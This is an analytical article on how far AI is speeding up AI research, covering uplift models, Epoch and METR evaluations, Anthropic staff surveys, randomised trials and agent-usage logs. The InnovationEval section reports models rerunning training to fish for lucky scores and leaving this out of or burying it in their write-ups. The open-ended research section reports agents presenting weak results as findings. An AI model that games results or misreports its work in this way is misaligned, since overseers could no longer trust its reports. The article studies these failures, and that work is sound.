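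Some of the extra code does something new but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. People may also write more code because AI has made it more fun. Much of the argument depends on the assumption that staff divide their time in the best way for research, and either possibility weakens that assumption.

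Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds these doubts more serious. Rush reasons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and around half of what remains has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the argument fails. That increase would mean an uplift of about 1.6 under the Cobb-Douglas formula. Kwa's main figures also assume that AI gives no help outside coding, which could make them too low. If AI made the rest of the work just 1.3 times faster, the uplift estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

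It seems fair to read the spring 2026 figure as an uplift somewhere between 1.5 and 3.5. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by measuring how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

Kwa converted an uplift of 2.83 into a research pace of 1.77 times normal by raising it to the power 0.55, the weight that Redwood Research gives to labour. Redwood also allows for ever-larger training runs, which AI does not speed up directly, and this lowers overall progress to about 1.5 times its normal pace. That fits the system card Anthropic released with Mythos Preview in April. As Kwa quotes it, acceleration was well short of a doubling and was mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

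### Working back from doubled progress

Cotra worked backward from METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. She inferred that Anthropic's researchers must be getting perhaps ten times as much work done.

A compute multiplier is an algorithmic improvement that gives the same capability as a stated increase in training compute. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. To double the rate of progress while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, multipliers must arrive more than twice as fast, because they have to supply all of the extra progress. If they normally supply a share s of progress, they must arrive 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is 3 times for a share of one half and 2.5 times for two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because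 the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers find multipliers by testing ideas, which takes both labour and compute. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so each has an exponent of one half. She also assumes that AI has not made the supply of experiment compute grow faster. A two- to threefold speed-up in finding multipliers then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour (2² to 3²). Redwood's central exponent of 0.55 would give a range of about 3.5 to 7.4 times, and its low exponent of 0.3 would give about 10 to 39 times.

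The last step accounts for the easy discoveries that months of fast progress have already used up. Growth in staff and compute used to offset such losses, but Cotra assumes that staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. She therefore raises her estimate to about 10, without using a formula, and calls the figure very uncertain.

A tenfold uplift is much more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. However, doing the work faster does not speed up progress by the same amount. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the example of the physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have finished the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice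 as fast.

The result also depends on the starting figure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, separates out the part of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI and puts AI's own contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. If Cotra's first two steps start from 1.7 instead of 2, they give a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6.

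Cotra's figure of 10 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's if AI helps only with coding. Under Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would take a hundred times as much code. With eight times as much code, the rest of researchers' work would have to go 12.5 times as fast to reach an uplift of 10, but only twice as fast to reach 4. Kwa's data come from the spring and Cotra's from the autumn, and Anthropic's models improved in between, which may explain part of the difference. But if the true figure is near 10, AI must now help greatly with reading, planning and analysis, or code output must have risen enormously since June.

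### Agents left alone with a research question

Tests of independent research seem to be evidence against this speed-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. It asked them to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, that would beat a strong existing method. It then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

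On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements outside the scope of the task. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A researcher working with such a model would have to check everything it reported.

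Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the SDPO technique from memory, having probably seen the paper in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original result. Epoch concludes that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks, so the common view that AI is already a capable engineer and lacks only research taste is a little too generous.

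*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on broader questions, taken from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper's central question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credit for GPUs, a computer and full web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in far more detail than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours.

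The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. Both used less than half of their model budget. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

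The team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all of the same failures. The sample was small, at two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But the scores were low enough that a mild bias would hardly change the result.

Agents do far better when they have a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat strong human results, including one on nanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 unassisted runs on a version of this contest, using 18 models and lasting up to eight days each. It says that the model developers' own tests of this kind are much smaller, such as OpenAI's, which used a single chip for less than a day.

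### METR's November update

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an update on publicly available models.

Measuring a time horizon gets harder as models improve. METR needs to know how long each task takes people, and paying experts to finish tasks that last weeks is slow and expensive. The update therefore adds tasks whose length METR estimated, some far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Only a person with the right knowledge can judge open-ended work such as a research plan, whereas a computer can check whether code works.

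According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR designs tests of AI, and when it asked models to design new ones, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

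Epoch found a similar gap when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capability index.

### Why weak results fit with a large speed-up

In the fixed-proportions example, the model contributes nothing to half of the researcher's work, yet uplift is 1.78. The model would score zero on a test of that half alone. It might also score zero on a test of whole projects, because a paper with good code and a bad research plan still gets rejected. But a researcher who supplies the plan can make full use of the model's good code.

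There is some direct evidence that Fable 5 speeds up research, even though it made no progress in Epoch's test. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up over a model that was already useful. This was a pilot, and the task had a clear number to improve, which suits AI, but Epoch's test would not have predicted such a gain.

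GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar contrast. It scored 15% on Epoch's test, and when Kirgis and colleagues tried it, it failed in much the same ways as Opus 4.8. Yet OpenAI advertised in July that the model had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this. If OpenAI's account is right, the company left one of the most concrete examples of a model speeding up its developer's research out of its release assessment.

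Supervision might also prevent some of the failures in the two rejected papers. A researcher who checked in once a day could have told the agent that its dataset was too small or that it should start again. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, because they wanted to know what happens when researchers hand over an entire project. Many forecasts of runaway progress depend on models completing entire projects alone, and the study is good evidence that the models of summer 2026 could not yet do so.

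Poor results in such tests still provide some evidence about acceleration. Suppose coding is half of research, models don't help with the other half, and the proportions are fixed. Uplift then cannot exceed 2, and by Redwood's rule of thumb overall progress cannot exceed about 1.3 times its normal pace. Models with weak judgement could therefore still produce a moderate acceleration. For them to double the pace of progress, they would have to help with much more than code, or quickly produced code would have to replace much of the other work.

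### Compute and judgement as bottlenecks

People who doubt large estimates of acceleration usually argue that research is limited by the compute for experiments, or by the judgement to choose them, rather than by coding.

Take compute first. If the cluster is full, a researcher with ten new ideas has to wait just like a researcher with one. The calculations by Kwa and Cotra already allow for this to some extent, since they give compute nearly half the weight. But the Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A less forgiving version of the CES function, with σ at one half and equal weights, gives

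algorithmic progress = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

If compute grows as usual, ten times the labour makes algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can double its pace. Overall progress could then never exceed about 1.7 times its old pace, and Cotra's calculation would have no solution. So whether AI can double progress without more chips depends largely on how well extra labour can replace experiments, and nobody has a good public measurement of that.

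One reply is that AI also helps researchers get more from the compute they have. The participants in METR's pilot were speeding up a fine-tuning script, and if a script runs twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Catching bugs before launch and stopping failed runs early also save compute. With Redwood's weight of 0.45 for compute, doubling the useful work from each chip would speed up algorithmic progress by a further factor of 1.37. This seems to me the best reply, because it shows how help with engineering can ease the shortage of compute.

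Developers are also buying more chips. Kwa estimates that compute is growing about threefold a year, which alone multiplies research inputs by roughly 1.6 a year. This growth eases the shortage, but it isn't evidence that AI is accelerating research, because compute was already growing quickly before AI helped much.

Another reply appeals to what has already happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steep drop in returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. If AI has caused most of a doubling, the ceiling of 1.7 must be wrong. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't use the doubling to settle the argument about compute. Less than three months before METR's estimate, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up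 of 1.7 times or more by November. Either their model overstated the obstacles or that estimate is too high.

The objection about judgement has better evidence, from the rejected papers and the test designs that METR's staff could not use. If people have to make every important decision, research can go only as fast as they can decide, and many new results may leave them with more to check.

Faster experimentation can replace some of this judgement. A researcher who can test five ideas in a week has less need to guess which one is best, provided there is enough compute to test them all. Researchers can also use the time they save on coding for decisions that models handle badly, but as coding gets faster, there are fewer hours left to save. In Kwa's model with σ at one half, coding takes only 17% of researchers' time once they produce eight times as much code. Most further uplift would then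 have to come from help with the other 83%.

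## Asking staff and running controlled trials

The most direct ways to measure researcher uplift are to ask researchers how much AI helps them and to time people working with and without it. Anthropic has mostly asked its staff, whose reported gains rose from about 2 times to about 12 times within a year. But in METR's best-known controlled trial, from early 2025, AI made programmers slower.

### Anthropic's staff figures

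Anthropic published the first three of these figures, and Cotra reported the fourth.

| Date | Model | Who answered | What they judged | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 staff, mainly heavy users | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff in varied roles | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2 times, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
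| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 staff, in a Slack poll | Productivity with the model against no AI at all | Geometric mean about 4 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Internal models | Not stated | Gain from using the models | About 12 times |

Opus 4.6 was the better model, but its survey mean was lower than that of Opus 4.5, probably because Anthropic had changed whom it asked. Earlier surveys had concentrated on "superusers", and in February the company deliberately added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Some respondents had used earlier versions of Opus 4.6, not the final one. So the two surveys can't show how much AI's help grew between November and February.

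Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure in the same month. In a podcast quoted in the forum discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. If he meant the overall pace of progress, this corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.45× to 1.6× under Redwood Research's rule of thumb, compared with the median of 2× that employees reported in the survey.

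For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff to compare their productivity with "zero AI assistance". It reported the geometric mean, which gives very high answers less influence than an ordinary average. The original system card didn't include the poll's size or exact question. METR later described it as a Slack poll of 130 people, and Anthropic gave more details in the system card for its next public model, Claude Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the survey described there was still about Mythos.

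Anthropic said it took the fourfold figure seriously but had also seen early enthusiasm fade. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed any cases where staff had underrated the model.

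The twelvefold figure is the weakest of the four. Cotra mentions it in one sentence, as informal self-reports from staff, and doesn't give the sample size, the question asked or the baseline. She notes that it agrees surprisingly well with her own estimate of about 10, based on the pace of Anthropic's progress. This agreement means little unless she and the staff were estimating the same quantity, and nothing published shows that they were.

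### METR's objections to the February survey

The February survey also asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act in steps). This question mattered more to Anthropic's safety case than the one on productivity, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's automated research tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the answers of 16 people to argue that the model could not automate research, and reported that none of them thought it met the threshold.

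METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that this survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR graded each of its objections. It considered these significant:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest one available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
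- **The respondents were probably not well calibrated.** METR's own trials had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work badly. It doubted even more that they could judge what a model might do with better tools when they had spent little time with it.
- **Anthropic had miscounted one answer.** Five of the 16 had at first given the model a higher chance. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or changed their view on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was fifteen people below 50% and one missing answer.

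METR removed the objection about the miscount from an updated version of its review, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR considered the sample size, the follow-up and the wording minor problems. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly. On the survey form, Anthropic told staff that their answers would help rule the threshold "out or in", and in one table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Either phrase might have nudged people towards a low answer.

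METR's more basic objection, which would apply even to a better survey, was that a company can have dramatic acceleration without full automation. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people still choose the direction of research. A truthful employee would say that such a system could not replace a researcher, even though progress might be several times faster.

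METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the risk report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model, and by months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. An unreleased model has no such record of public use, so a reviewer has to rely much more on what the developer provides, including its staff surveys.

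METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "very unlikely" (below 1%) option or a free choice of percentage. It also asked Anthropic to report how long respondents had used the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic did not follow up this time.

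At most five of 18 people gave Mythos Preview an even chance or better, compared with five of 16 for the weaker Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. Either staff had come to expect more of an entry-level researcher, or the survey was too small to distinguish the two models. Anthropic based its decision mainly on its daily use of the model and the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on the survey answers.

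### What a true fourfold gain would imply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered what would follow if Mythos Preview's uplift really were fourfold. Progress would already be close to the doubling in the company's threshold. He would have cut his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years, and his forecast for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to 2.5.

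He thought this very unlikely. His own guess for Mythos Preview was an uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both. He also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He mainly objected that Anthropic had published a number consistent with a radical change in the pace of research without making clear what it meant or whether the company believed it. Outsiders could not check the number against their own experience because the model was not generally available.

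Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Greenblatt distinguishes several things that an employee might have in mind when reporting a fourfold gain:

- everyone at the company working four times faster, without AI;
- the company having four times as many people, without AI;
- last week's work taking four times as long without AI.

Having four times as many people would be worth much less than having everyone work four times faster. Asking staff how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI measures a third thing, because that work includes tasks nobody would have attempted without AI.

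In interpreting the poll, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt estimates that it would take about a 5-fold uplift. For 40 to be right under his formula, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, lower than any value he considers plausible. He allows for the simpler explanation that the poll mostly measured general impressions, and that a reported 40 would correspond to a much smaller true uplift.

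Later events suggest that Greenblatt may have been too cautious, and that people outside Anthropic can misjudge its progress too. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. That doesn't show that the fourfold figure for April was right, because the company had stronger models by autumn.

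### Speed and value

METR tried to write better questions for its own survey, which ran from February to April 2026. It collected usable answers from 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Its main innovation was to ask separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful the person's work has become to them, their team or their managers).

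The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One question was how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR expected higher answers to the question about copies, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but it did not clearly find them. It also found that answers differed between two questions that should have produced matching ones, so the same people can give noticeably different figures depending on the wording.

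METR explains the gap between speed and value with an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI. Without AI the site would have taken 30 times as long. If AI does nothing for the other 36 hours, the gain in speed is

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on that website. If the website is worth no more than an ordinary four hours of work, there is no gain in value. So someone can answer 4 to a question about speed even though their research is going no faster. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents were thinking about speed this way.

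Some respondents also appear to have overstated the value. METR looked closely at seven who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others described their agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. Another respondent's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

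METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the errors that METR's trials had revealed, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans towards the first explanation.

The survey's sample is clearly weak. METR recruited through GitHub, conference directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. Still, METR asked everyone the same questions about different dates, and Anthropic has not publicly done the same. The median respondent estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

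### The 2025 trial

METR distrusts such answers because of a randomised trial it ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose real tasks from their own projects and described each one in advance. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time would reflect the effect of AI, within the limits of a small sample.

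METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80.

The slowdown result is out of date because it came from early-2025 models, and it was measured on developers working on projects they already knew well. The error in their estimates is still relevant, because they were judging their own recent work and thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

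That error and METR's later survey allow a rough correction of Anthropic's figures. The developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119/80), and survey respondents reported gains in speed 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as their gains in value. If Anthropic's staff made the same error and were thinking of speed, the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview falls to an uplift between 1.25 and 1.8, which includes Greenblatt's guess, and the twelvefold figure from the autumn falls to between 3.7 and 5.3.

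The corrected figures are still unreliable. Sixteen programmers using early tools are a poor guide to AI researchers who have worked with agents every day for a year, and nobody knows whether the error grows in proportion to the true gain. But misjudged time alone would reduce the fourfold figure only to about 2.7. Reaching Greenblatt's 1.55 also requires assuming that much of the extra work has little value.

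### Why the second trial became unreliable

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the trial to measure the current effect of AI. The main reason, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), was that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial was therefore most likely to miss the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

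Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

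Developers who ran several AI agents at once often worked on an unrelated task while an agent was busy, and then found it hard to say how long either task had taken. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for two hours and records two hours for each, the trial counts six hours of work instead of two. Some developers also failed to complete the tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them.

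METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It believes AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The design had worked in early 2025 because people were still willing to do half their work without AI. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to that, so this kind of trial is least reliable when the effect is large.

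METR has since tried two ways around the problem. One was to ask an AI model to estimate how long people's work would have taken without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied this method to 5,305 sessions that seven METR technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper limit and puts the actual gain in productivity substantially lower. A twelvefold time saving on tasks done with AI was therefore believable even in January 2026, but it does not imply a twelvefold gain in productivity.

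The other was to compare two models and leave out the condition without AI. METR did this in its November 2026 pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Participants did not have to give up AI, and because they all had the same task, they could not hold back a favourite one. METR also counted only active human time, so waiting for an agent did not distort the result. But the 1.8-fold gain is relative to Opus 4.6. Finding the uplift over no AI would require multiplying that gain by the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which METR did not measure.

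### Using these methods inside a developer

A developer can survey its staff within days of giving them a new model, long before any release assessment, even if no outsider will ever use the model. The results show how much staff believe the model helps them. If the company asked the same people the same question every few months, the results could also show whether the help was growing, since a constant exaggeration would cancel out. Anthropic's published figures can't show this because the respondents changed each time, and the way the company collected answers changed at least once.

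METR suggests asking managers and people who study productivity, because they see more than one person's work. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they are not a representative sample, and would ideally have an outside group conduct the interviews. Either approach would probably produce better estimates of the company's uplift than a quick poll of users, but the company would still depend on judgement.

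Even if every employee answered accurately, their answers would not show how much the company as a whole had accelerated, because work that AI has not sped up still slows the rest. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's post pointed out that people who have just received a new model may think of the tasks it has transformed and overlook this remaining work. Another replied that the company could move people and money to the new bottleneck. Greenblatt agreed that bottlenecks matter but doubted that they were the main reason for the gap between 4 and 1.55.

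Unlike a survey, a trial can establish that a model saves people time on particular tasks. But a developer that ran one would have to withhold its best model from some of its researchers, and would lose more progress the more the model helps. The trial would also take time. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

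The researchers in such a trial would also affect one another. Suppose half of them get the new model and launch twice as many experiments on a shared cluster. The other half then wait longer for chips, and the trial overstates the benefit to the company because part of the measured difference comes from the comparison group slowing down. If the first half use the model to build tools that everyone adopts, the trial understates the benefit. Assigning the model to whole teams would reduce the second problem, but a company has few teams and they do very different work.

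Both methods also measure how much more an individual person gets done. METR acknowledges that even a good measure of individual value would leave out research that AI agents contribute on their own. An agent that works overnight on a project no employee would have started doesn't save anyone time, so it could speed up the company's research without affecting survey answers or recorded hours.

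## Counting the work that agents do inside a company

A company's computer logs record work that a survey may miss, such as what an agent does overnight. They show when each agent ran, how much text it processed, what code it changed and which experiments it started. The logs begin on the first day of internal use and cover models the company will never sell, so a developer can see a change in agent activity long before it writes a system card. Employees don't have to work without AI for a comparison or guess how long a task would have taken without it.

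Anthropic published figures of this kind in June, September and October 2026. OpenAI published most of its own in one post, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. Nearly all of these figures measure how much work agents do, not how much faster research goes.

### Running time and spending

To measure running time, a developer divides the total hours its agents run by the hours its staff work. OpenAI counts eight hours of running as one agent-workday. Its research organisation logged less agent time than human time before June 2026, but by mid-August it logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

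OpenAI's figure is less than it sounds, because agents can run at night and at weekends. One agent running nonstop for a week would log 21 agent-workdays, or 4.2 for each day of a five-day human week. The figure therefore equals less than one continuously running agent per researcher, or about three running only in office hours. Use is uneven, though, and a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

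That count of simultaneous agents includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. If a log of running time also counts subagents separately, the total can rise without any more work getting done. An agent might do a job alone in an hour, or split it among five subagents that run for half an hour each. The job finishes sooner, but the logged time rises from one hour to at least two and a half. A faster model reduces the logged time for the same work.

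Waiting can inflate the figure further. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the hours of interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. The Chinese news report *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (腾讯科技) adds that this ratio excludes fully autonomous agents, and that the combined hours of both kinds first passed human hours in March.

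But Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that these agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Accounts of the study differ on how much more. Dominguez (2026) writes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the agent is idle for 80% of an interactive session. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of session delays come from waiting for people, a figure that doesn't show how long the delays are. If Dominguez is right and the 6-to-1 ratio counts whole sessions, agents did only 1.2 hours of work for each hour an employee worked. If the ratio counts only active time, they did six hours.

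Another way to measure use is to multiply the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the developer's agents read and write by the price it charges customers. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, up from modest use at the start of the year. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Over 230 working days, that is about $140,000 and $1.6 million per person.

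OpenAI runs the models itself, so these sums are not what it pays. They rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model or when an agent rereads a long file at every step, and they fall when prices are cut, even if researchers work the same way as before. High spending is still some evidence, though weak, that the help is valuable, because the company could have sold that computing power or used it for experiments. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had to pay for the tokens from a budget they could spend on something else.

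### Code merged and the share written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, tracks how many lines of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

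Elsewhere in the article, Anthropic gives 2021–2025 as the baseline for the same eightfold figure. Output was already climbing in 2025, so the two baselines shouldn't give exactly the same multiple. The difference matters little for the general picture, but calculating uplift requires knowing which baseline is right.

Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures how much code is written and not how good it is. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, some of the early growth came from code that was harder to build on.

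In the October study, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't explain the whole increase. But employees choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just when they have a lot of code to write.

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only lines merged to production that the company's records can trace to Claude.

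The two headline numbers are hard to reconcile. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged then. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more by hand than they did before. Anthropic's explanation of the records suggests that the remaining 20% includes some of Claude's work that the records missed and code that other software generated automatically.

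A share also stops being informative as it approaches 100%. A much better model might raise the share of code written by AI only from 95% to 98%.

### Experiments and requests for help

Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting lines of code. In August 2026, OpenAI's number of experiments per person running them was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

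The number of experiments also rose along with the supply of chips, as OpenAI acknowledges. A team that gets twice as much compute and keeps its experiments the same size can run twice as many without any help from AI. Running smaller experiments also raises the count, as does running pointless ones, such as the repeated training runs in Epoch's test of independent research. OpenAI could separate AI's effect from that of extra chips by comparing researchers who had similar compute but used agents to different degrees.

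Compute can also move between projects, so counting the activity around only one model is risky. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, work on other models took up about 85% of the GPU capacity freed in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed.

Perhaps the most persuasive of OpenAI's figures is the drop in new posts per day in an internal channel where researchers get help from other teams with technical problems. Some teams also held office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to spend the time improving its systems.

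Better infrastructure or a move to private messages could also explain fewer posts, though OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the traffic. The number of posts falls when researchers no longer need a colleague's time, which frees that time for other work, whereas most of the other measures can rise merely because agents are busy.

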